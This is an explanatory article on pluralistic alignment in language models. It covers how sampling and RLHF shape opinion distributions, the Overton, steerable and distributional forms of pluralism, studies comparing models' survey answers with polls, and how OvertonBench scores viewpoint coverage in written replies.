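# Diversity and consensus of opinion in language models, and how opinion summaries are evaluated

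## What does it mean for a language model to reflect diverse opinions or to generate consensus?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about abortion, immigration and local traffic as well as about facts. On questions like these no single answer satisfies everyone. A model can argue for one view, set out several, or propose wording that people on different sides might all accept. Research on which of these a model does, and how well, goes by the name of pluralistic alignment. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values; "pluralistic" acknowledges that people's values differ.)

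*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), uses the hypothetical case of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Half of the people want a broad expansion (view A), 30% want expansion with exemptions (view B), and 20% want to keep car access as it is (view C). Reflecting the city's opinion could mean several things, and a model that does one of them may well fail to do the others.

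### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This random selection, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

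Suppose someone asks for a one-letter answer to the city's question, and the model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Each request returns one letter, so a thousand separate requests return roughly 500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs. Those shares are the model's opinion distribution on the question. In a longer answer, the model samples every token this way, and an early "Yes" or "No" influences everything after it.

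Whoever runs the model can make the draw more or less random through a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the share of A climbs from 50% to about 66%, while C drops from 20% to about 11%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and B and C vanish from the one-letter answers, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same as before. (Even then some variation remains in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to the load on the server: the number of requests that the server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and with it the rounding errors.)

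A single reply is poor evidence of a model's opinion. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot on the answering side never settles on a secret object; its replies only have to be consistent with one another. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies, and if the player regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits. To measure a model's opinions, researchers need many replies or the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. Wu and Bodhwani add that token probabilities, repeated answers and a model's own estimate of the percentages are separate measurements that nobody should treat as interchangeable.

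The model learns these probabilities in training. During pre-training, it processes trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and is adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. Barolo notes that patterns common in the text become common in the output, while rare ones stay rare. So the model starts out with something like a distribution of opinion, but it comes from people who write on the web rather than from the residents of the city.

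Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and suits human preferences. Developers usually begin with examples of instructions and good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks among the earliest and most influential methods. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and from these comparisons developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like a text. If people preferred answer y to answer y′ for the prompt x, training lowers the quantity

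−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

so that the score r of the preferred answer rises above the score of the other. The reward model is usually a language model too, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. It stands in for the human raters while developers train the main model to write answers that score higher.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer for view A and 40% prefer an answer for view B. The quantity above is lowest, on average, when the A answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the B answer, so the scores reflect how close the split was. But each text has only one score, and training that simply maximises it pushes the main model towards the A answer every time, much as it would if the raters had been unanimous. Developers usually soften this effect by limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. *Whose Alignment?*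 (2026) accordingly warns that RLHF on aggregated preferences may encode a consensus value system.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, terms that most later work has kept.

A single response shows Overton pluralism if it presents the range of reasonable viewpoints on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Asked about the car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic model would give one response that sets out A, B and C with the reasons for each.

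Such a reply can fail by leaving C out or by including a view that nobody in the city supports. Wu and Bodhwani measure the first failure by coverage, the share of human-supported views that appear in the reply, and the second by validity, the share of views in the reply that have human support. A reply that offers A, B and a total ban on private cars scores 2/3 on both. Whether a reply is complete depends on where the window ends. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum level of support as one way to set that limit. With a minimum of 25%, view C falls outside and a reply with only A and B is complete. A window that is too wide can lead to false balance, the equal treatment of views with very unequal support. One remedy they propose is to state how much support each view has, which models did badly in 2024.

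A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully takes up a particular viewpoint when asked to. For example, a user might tell the model to give priority to people with limited mobility, and the model should then answer accordingly, probably with something like view B. It is harder to get a model to change its answer faithfully than to get it to change its answer at all. Suppose the city's shopkeepers hold A, B and C in shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, and a model whose ordinary answers match the whole city gives C every time it is asked to answer as a shopkeeper. Its answers have shifted in the right direction, but they are now further from the views of real shopkeepers. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, has risen from 0.3 to 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the distances before and after steering because this can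 detect stereotyping that would be missed by checking only whether the answer changed.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to a single user as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because accurately guessing one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

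A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as the people it is compared with, called the reference population. Each reply may give only one view, but if 50% of the population holds view A, 30% B and 20% C, about 500 of a thousand replies should favour A, 300 B and 200 C. Researchers test for this by comparing models' survey answers with opinion polls. A single measure of the distance between the two distributions can mislead. A model with shares of 60%, 40% and 0% and a model with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% are both 0.2 away from this population, but only the first omits view C entirely. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a model matching the population would reproduce harmful opinions if they are popular, and that random variation is unwelcome in settings such as customer support.

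These properties can conflict. If a model lists A, B and C in every reply, each user sees the full range of views, but the replies don't follow the 50–30–20 split. If each reply instead argues for one view, in those proportions, half of the users see only the case for A. Sorensen and colleagues concede that one model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions, and they see different uses for each, such as matching frequencies to simulate a survey and presenting the full range of views to give advice.

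### Whose opinions count

These claims mean little without a named reference population. The shares of 50%, 30% and 20% describe the city's residents. Commuters or the whole country might well divide differently, in which case no single set of answers could match them all. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general product like ChatGPT, and they leave the question open. Overton pluralism also needs a population, because a view belongs in the window only if somebody holds it or judges it reasonable. Steering a model towards the views of shopkeepers likewise requires evidence from shopkeepers.

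A model that matches the opinions of a whole population also does not necessarily match those of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani demonstrate this with an invented two-option question, and their argument also applies to the car-free streets example. If the city is split into two districts of equal size, support for A, B and C might be 80%, 10% and 10% in the centre and 20%, 50% and 30% in the outskirts, which gives 50%, 30% and 20% for the whole city. A model that swaps the two districts' answers still reproduces the citywide distribution exactly, at a distance of zero, but is 0.6 away from the truth in each district.

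Dividing a population into smaller groups makes each group's opinions harder to measure. A random poll of 1,000 residents estimates a 20% share to within about 2.5 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence. For a subgroup of 50 people, the margin grows to about 11 points, so an apparent error in the model may be sampling error in the poll.

### An answer, a summary and a consensus statement

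An opinion summary, a consensus statement and an answer that lists several views can look alike. Each might be a short paragraph about car-free streets that mentions more than one concern, but each has to meet different criteria.

An answer that lists different views draws on what the model learned in training. It might read: "Supporters of a broad expansion point to cleaner air and safer streets. Some people would support it only with exemptions for disabled drivers and deliveries. Others would keep the current access because shops depend on it." This can be a good answer even if nobody in the city has given an opinion. As with Overton pluralism, it fails if it omits a reasonable view or includes an unreasonable one.

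An opinion summary reports what a set of people said, including where they disagree. Suppose the city collects comments from 1,000 residents whose views divide in the same proportions as the whole city's. A sound summary would be: "About half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change." The summary fails if it drops the 200 comments for no change, misstates the balance, or credits residents with arguments they never made. Because a summary is judged against the comments, it would be wrong to mention support for no change if nobody had written in to support it, even though an answer meant to list the range of opinions would be incomplete without that view.

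A consensus statement is meant to win the endorsement of a particular group's members. Sorensen and colleagues mention that DeepMind trained a model in 2022 to write such statements. One for the city might read: "The city should add car-free streets in stages, guarantee access for people with limited mobility and for deliveries, and review the effects after a year." If 90% of A's supporters, all of B's and half of C's endorsed it, it would have the support of 85% of the city and would succeed as a consensus statement. It would fail badly as a summary, because it proposes a review that no resident had asked for and omits that half of the city wanted to go further and a fifth wanted no change.

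By contrast, supporters of A and of C can both confirm that the accurate summary describes their dispute correctly, but it brings them no closer to a common position. Asking raters "Do you agree with this text?" is therefore ambiguous, since they could take it to mean "Is this what we said?" or "Is this what I want?"

A consensus statement fails most clearly when part of the group rejects it. If all of C's supporters reject it, at most 80% of the group supports it, and whether that still counts as consensus depends on how one adds up approval across people. A statement can also fail by being too vague to decide anything, such as "Streets should work for everyone," which 95% of the group might approve. Wu and Bodhwani treat consensus-seeking as an alternative to matching a distribution, and they caution against assuming that broad agreement preserves the underlying disagreement. Their classification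 has no separate category for opinion summaries.

### What researchers have studied so far

That classification crosses the three forms of pluralism with three kinds of human reference: an aggregate population, countries or regions, and subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 papers that were public by October 14, 2026, of which 29 pursued one of the three forms and tested it against identifiable people. Some papers count more than once, so the 29 papers fill 38 places in the grid: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. One of the four is Fu, Son and Bogunovic's *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts RLHF so that even a small model gives several perspectives in one reply.

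The imbalance is large, but the counts are uncertain. Wu and Bodhwani say that their collection is not a census and had no independent second coder, and they mark one of the four Overton entries as borderline because its authors describe their aim as distributional. The entry rule also shrinks the Overton row by excluding several papers that discuss the idea but specify no human reference, including the 2024 roadmap. All four Overton entries use an aggregate population, so no eligible study in this collection has tested whether a model's reply covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup regard as reasonable.

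## Do models' answers to survey questions match the spread of human opinion?

To test a model for distributional pluralism, researchers ask it questions from an opinion poll and compare the distribution of its answers with the share of the population that gave each answer. The match is usually poor. Models can come close to a population's average opinion, but their answers tend to vary much less than people's, and they can be badly wrong about particular groups even when they seem to match the population overall.

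### From a poll question to a distance

Suppose a poll offers three answers to the question about car-free streets: A (broad expansion), B (expansion with exemptions) and C (no change). A researcher gives the model the question with its lettered options and records the probability of each letter as the next token. If A gets 0.27, B 0.45 and C 0.18, the remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that aren't answers. To exclude those, the researcher divides each letter's probability by 0.90, which gives shares of 30%, 50% and 20%. If a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, the researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers.

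The poll gives the human shares, which in the city example are 50%, 30% and 20%. The researcher then needs a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use the Wasserstein distance, W. It is the least effort that turns one distribution into the other, where effort means the share moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. They chose it because survey options usually have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, so they define

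alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

and average this over all questions. In the example, moving 20 points by one step, from B to A, turns the model's shares into the city's. W is therefore 0.2, and the alignment is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, instead subtract the Jensen-Shannon distance from one. This distance takes no account of the order of the options. *CultureBank* (2024), a later study that follows the same procedure, gives the formula:

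JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)).

P and Q are the two distributions, M is the average of the two, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over the options. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the city and the model, M is 40%, 40% and 20%, so

KL(P‖M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.161 − 0.125 + 0 = 0.036.

KL(Q‖M) has the same value, because the model's shares only swap A and B. The distance is √0.036, or about 0.19, and the similarity is 0.81.

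The table applies both measures to four invented models, each compared with the city's 50–30–20.

| Model's shares of A, B and C | Wasserstein alignment | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| one third each | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Shifting 20 points from A to C rather than to B doubles the Wasserstein penalty but barely changes the Jensen-Shannon similarity. The model that always gives the city's most popular answer does worst on both measures, as it should if the aim is to match the spread. But a model that splits its probability evenly whatever the question does rather well, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about the population.

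Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. The distance of 0.19 above would be 0.16 if it were calculated with natural logarithms. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which tests a small open model on part of Durmus and colleagues' dataset, warns that its values are not comparable with those of other evaluations on the same data.

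### The 2023 studies

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

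The study included base models, which are only pre-trained, and models trained further on human feedback. OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Its base model davinci aligned almost equally with very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774). Alignment was lower for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, at 0.661 with very conservative people and 0.721 with liberals. So text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals but matched their opinions less closely than davinci did.

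Both can be true because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option on a typical question, while people, even within one party, were divided. To check whether it was picking each group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the groups' distributions toward their most common answers, as a low temperature does to a model's. They found that text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. They describe the result as almost a caricature of these groups.

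The evidence on human feedback is mixed, since AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models. The base models' better scores also call for some caution, because an even split across the answers scores well too. The smaller of OpenAI's two base models, ada, scored better than davinci for all five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. When the researchers told models which group to imitate, all except ada moved somewhat closer to that group. That is what one would expect if part of ada's score came from spreading probability widely rather than from information about what people think.

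This imitation test covered 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Santurkar and colleagues described each group in three ways and kept the best result for each question, which favours the models. Even so, the gains were modest, and models that had represented some groups better than others still did.

Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison beyond the United States. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested a single Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and a written set of principles. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to the opinions of people who speak those languages.

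The model's answers were often far more lopsided than those of any surveyed population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians surveyed chose the economy.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards that country's on average, but on some questions it moved them too far. About 31% of Russian respondents called sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable". The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond, so its error grew from 30 points to 43.

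The two studies differ on whether human feedback changes whose views a model reflects. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on which populations the model resembled. They note that feedback-trained models tend to spread probability less evenly over the answer options than pre-trained ones. OpinionQA compared finished products that may have differed in other ways too, so the evidence that feedback training concentrates answers is stronger than the evidence that it changes whose views a model reflects.

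### Simulated respondents

A model might match the spread of human opinion better if it answered as many different people instead of as one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in *Out of One, Many* (2022). For each respondent in a US election survey, they wrote a short first-person description with details such as age, race, gender, ideology and party, and had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for…". They call the resulting answers a silicon sample. Because the descriptions come from a representative survey, the sample has a representative mix of people even though the model's training text doesn't.

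GPT-3's simulated vote shares were close to the real ones. Among people who had voted for one of the two main candidates, the Republican share was 40.4% in 2012, 47.7% in 2016 and 41.2% in 2020. GPT-3 gave 39.1%, 43.2% and 47.2%. Its simulated votes agreed with the real votes in 85% to 89% of cases.

Much of this success probably comes from the descriptions, which state each person's party and ideology. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, whose votes are easy to predict, but in 2020 it was 53% among independents who leaned toward neither party, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters especially hard to predict. In a broader test, they predicted each of twelve survey answers from the other eleven, and found that the answers were about as strongly related in the silicon sample as among people.

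Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, were much less favourable about ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They gave it the profiles of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 surveys, about 30 times each, and had it rate feelings towards social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The model's average was within one standard deviation of the human average for all 11 groups they could compare, and its ranking of the groups was largely right.

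The simulated answers varied less than people's did on how much more warmly partisans rate their own party than the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 in the simulation, so the simulated answers had only about a quarter of the real variance. A researcher who planned a survey from the simulation would therefore recruit far too few people. An 80% chance of detecting that the gap had grown since 2012 would require 129 people according to the human data, but 16 according to the simulated data.

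Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how traits such as age, race or education predict the ratings. 48% of the coefficients from simulated answers differed significantly from those based on real ones, and 32% of the differing coefficients had the opposite sign. Simulated Democrats also rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points in some cases. Averaging over the parties hid much of the error.

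A total can completely hide errors of this sort, as it did for the model that swapped the city's two districts. In Wu and Bodhwani's original example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A over option B. A model that predicts 20% and 80% instead would score a perfect 1 overall on OpinionQA's measure but 0.4 for each group. The total can also mislead when the groups differ in size. If the group that favours A makes up 60% of the population, support for A is 56% and the model predicts 44%, an error of 12 points in the total but 60 in each group. Wu and Bodhwani present the swap as a mathematical possibility, not a finding about real models, but it is reason enough to check each group separately.

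### Moral dilemmas

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on moral choices. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly preferable, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In another 680, neither action is clearly preferable, such as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. There is no opinion poll for these scenarios, so the study can't show whether models match a population. It measures how certain the models are and whether their certainty depends on the wording.

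Each scenario came in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders of the actions. The researchers sampled several replies to each form and worked out which action each reply favoured. Averaging over the forms gives the model's opinion distribution, but a 50–50 average can arise in different ways. One model might always refuse to help the mother under three of the forms and always agree under the other three, while another might be evenly divided under all six. Only the second is undecided in any useful sense. To tell them apart, Scherrer and colleagues measure the uncertainty within each form by its entropy, −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, this is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

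Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some, however, were uncertain about clear cases because their answers changed with the wording. Others had firm preferences in ambiguous cases, where the commercial models tended to agree with one another, especially GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2. If people are split on such cases, competing products that lean the same way would give users a narrower range of answers than the number of products suggests.

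### What newer models have changed

All the models above are from before 2025. Later work has mostly tested simulated respondents and found the same problems. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found that chatbots' survey answers were too uniform and suggested that the models favour the most common response. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to compare a quick way of generating samples of simulated respondents with a slower one. The quick samples were at least as good as the slow ones, but both "diverge meaningfully from our reference human samples".

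The polling firm Verasight has published several tests with similar results. In the first, simulated answers did not match real ones well, according to *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025). For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put outside researchers' questions to 2,000 US adults and a matching set of simulated respondents. The simulation failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but academic studies without that interest also support it.

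*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method with better results, which PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model replies in its own words, and software turns the reply into a distribution over a rating scale by measuring how similar it is to a reference sentence for each point. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by people's intention to buy them with about 90% of the reliability that people show when asked twice. The spread of the ratings was also realistic. This suggests that some of the missing variety in earlier simulations came from asking the model directly for a number. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on abortion or immigration, since opinions about personal-care products rarely divide people by party or religion.

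*Answering the persona, not the person* also cites a 2026 test on a round of the European Social Survey. The median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries, and it covers only averages. A 2026 review of 25 studies, also cited in the paper, found good matches for some outcomes but distorted groups and cultural errors for others.

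These results don't establish a trend from 2023 to 2026, because the questions, populations and measures all differ. Researchers also now have more choices to make within a single study. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the description, and the method of sampling answers on a scale. Answers can also change over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, and the answers after a late-June update to ChatGPT differed markedly from those in April.

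### The forced-choice objection

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) dispute an assumption behind everything so far, that a model's choice among fixed options tells us something about its behaviour elsewhere. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the rich are too highly taxed", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

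When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose, all ten models they tested often gave no valid answer. Even the most compliant one failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Many of these would be good answers under Overton pluralism, but the test counts them as invalid.

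Pressing the models to answer had inconsistent effects. The researchers added instructions to answer only with a label, and then threats such as "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the researchers added threats.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Each model's overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The models' positions changed again when they could answer freely in writing.

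The same objection applies to OpinionQA's method, although it uses no threats. It forces a choice by taking only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaling them to total 100%. In the car-free streets example, the letters had a combined probability of 0.90. If A, B and C had received 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, the result would still have been 30–50–20, even though the model would have begun its reply with something else 90% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and option orders and report that the results held. They also concede that nobody knew whether alignment on multiple-choice questions carries over to conversation.

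Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, list two further studies that independently found the problem with wording. They also report that Labat and colleagues (2026) couldn't survey base models because the answers depended too much on the phrasing. This is another reason to be careful with OpinionQA's scores for base models.

Some researchers defend the fixed format for limited purposes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the Political Compass Test because it gives a consistent basis for comparing many models. It adds that the results are evidence of a model's position on this test, not of how the model reasons when it can answer freely. It also cites earlier research in which models leaned in the same direction on several different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own data offer some support for this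 consistency, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten paraphrases, although their exact positions changed.

Another response is to measure how wording affects the answers, as Scherrer and colleagues did in 2023 with their six question forms. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general scheme that treats an observed difference as the sum of a real property of the model, an effect of the method, and random error. Researchers would report a model's instability separately from its position and from the range of views it covers. The scheme is theoretical, but researchers can easily meet its main requirement, which is to ask every question in several ways and publish the variation.

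Lerner and Yvon use texts from political parties instead of questionnaires. They measure perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. If a model treated parties equally, they argue, their texts would be equally predictable. They ranked five party families in ten languages, scoring them from 0 for the least predictable to 4 for the most. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Across ten models, social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Base models and their post-trained versions gave very similar results.

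This method avoids forced choices and works on base models, but a party's texts might be hard to predict because of their style or because few of them were in the training data. Neither shows what a chatbot will tell a user about immigration. To find that out, researchers have to examine [written answers to open questions](#), including how many viewpoints the answers cover.

Survey questions are still useful for narrower purposes. By keeping the wording constant, researchers can use them to check whether one model leans further in some direction than another, whether an update has changed a model's answers, and whether a model puts nearly all its probability on one option when people are divided. But a difference between two models means little unless it is larger than the change in each model's answers when the question is paraphrased.

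## Do models' written answers cover the range of viewpoints people hold?

Most model replies represent fewer than half of the viewpoints that researchers find among people, but how far they fall short depends heavily on what counts as a viewpoint. Chatbots normally answer in paragraphs, so a single reply can present several views, whereas a multiple-choice test would force the chatbot to pick one. To test a written reply for Overton pluralism, researchers need a list of the views people hold on the question and a way to decide which of them the reply represents.

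### How OvertonBench measures coverage

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, in which people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it. The researchers recruited 1,208 English speakers in the US, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three questions from a pool of 60. Fifteen questions are political, on topics such as tariffs and gun control, and the other 45 concern values and everyday life ("Is piracy theft?").

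For each question, participants first wrote a short statement of their view. They then read replies from eight models in random order and rated each reply from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for large-group discussions, identifies viewpoints by clustering people who voted alike. It splits off people who are far from every existing cluster and merges clusters that are very similar, so nobody has to set the number of viewpoints in advance. The researchers ran it with many settings and, for each question, kept the result with the clearest separation between clusters. The clusters seem to reflect real disagreements. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements from their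 own cluster and disapproved of 6%, while they approved of 49% of the statements from other clusters and disapproved of 38%.

A reply covers a cluster if its members give it an average rating of at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". For one question,

coverage = (number of clusters the reply covers) / (number of clusters).

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted version, which adds up the share of participants in each covered cluster.

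The threshold is stricter than the formal definition, which counts a view as covered if a majority of its holders feel represented. If three of a cluster's five members give a 5 and the other two give a 1, the average is 3.4 and the cluster counts as uncovered.

### What happens when every cluster counts equally

Suppose 60 people, about as many as answered each question in the study, discuss the car-free streets and fall into four clusters. Two models reply, and the members of each cluster give these average ratings:

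| Cluster | Members | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 30 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Expansion with exemptions | 18 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| No change, to protect shops | 9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| No change, to keep traffic off side streets | 3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| **Coverage** | | **2/4 = 0.50** | **3/4 = 0.75** |
| **Weighted coverage** | | **48/60 = 0.80** | **30/60 = 0.50** |

The second reply scores higher on coverage although it fails to represent half of the participants, because three people who worry about side streets count for as much as 30 who want a broad expansion. This follows from the definition of Overton pluralism, in which a view is either in the window or outside it, but it makes the score sensitive to how the algorithm groups participants. If the algorithm had merged the two clusters that want no change, the merged cluster's average rating would be 2.5 for the first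 reply and 4.05 for the second. Both replies would then cover two clusters out of three, even though no one had changed their mind, while the weighted scores would stay at 0.80 and 0.50.

The same thing happens in the real data. On climate policy, the participants formed four clusters, one of which contained about 80% of them. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only that cluster, and four other models covered only a cluster with about 5% of participants. All five models scored 0.25, but the weighted score was 0.80 for o4-mini and 0.05 for the other four. The remaining three models covered none of the clusters.

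Some clusters are even smaller. The answers on conversion therapy for gay people formed 13 clusters, and several models covered two of them, which together held 82% of the participants. Only about 60 people answered, so the other 11 clusters averaged about one member each. A reply would have to satisfy all of these people to reach the maximum score of 1.0. Part of the gap between the models' scores and the maximum therefore comes from the clustering. Requiring a minimum level of support, which Sorensen and colleagues suggested as a limit for the window, would remove that part.

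### How the models scored

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Google's Gemma 3-27B) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3), with an average of 0.39. A model that covered exactly one cluster on every question would score 0.17. Counting a cluster as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.69, so different models leave out partly different views.

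The models look worse on the weighted measure. A reply that satisfied only the largest cluster on each question would score 0.524. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530 and the other seven models scored below 0.524, so they often failed to satisfy even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may disagree about whether a reply represents it. A cluster of one is satisfied if its only member rates the reply 4, but a cluster of 50 has to average 4, which is hard if its members have different standards.

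The ranking of the models deserves little weight. On the unweighted score, only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The order also depends on the type of question. o4-mini came first on the political questions (0.36) and seventh on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions (0.22) and first on the others (0.49). This may explain why o4-mini came first in an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 participants and 30 questions. In the later paper, they describe a pilot study of the same size, with all its questions taken from a political dataset.

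Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers also built an automated judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and their ratings of seven replies, and had it predict their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the mean of the participant's other seven ratings as the prediction gives an error of 0.70, so the judge is only slightly more accurate.

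The paper's main result for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results on the 15 political questions. To calculate it, the paper replaces the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's and ranks all eight models again. Seven of the eight scores in each comparison therefore still come from human ratings, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The paper also lists each model's human score next to its predicted score, and the rank correlation between those two columns is only about 0.26. This low correlation is mostly due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

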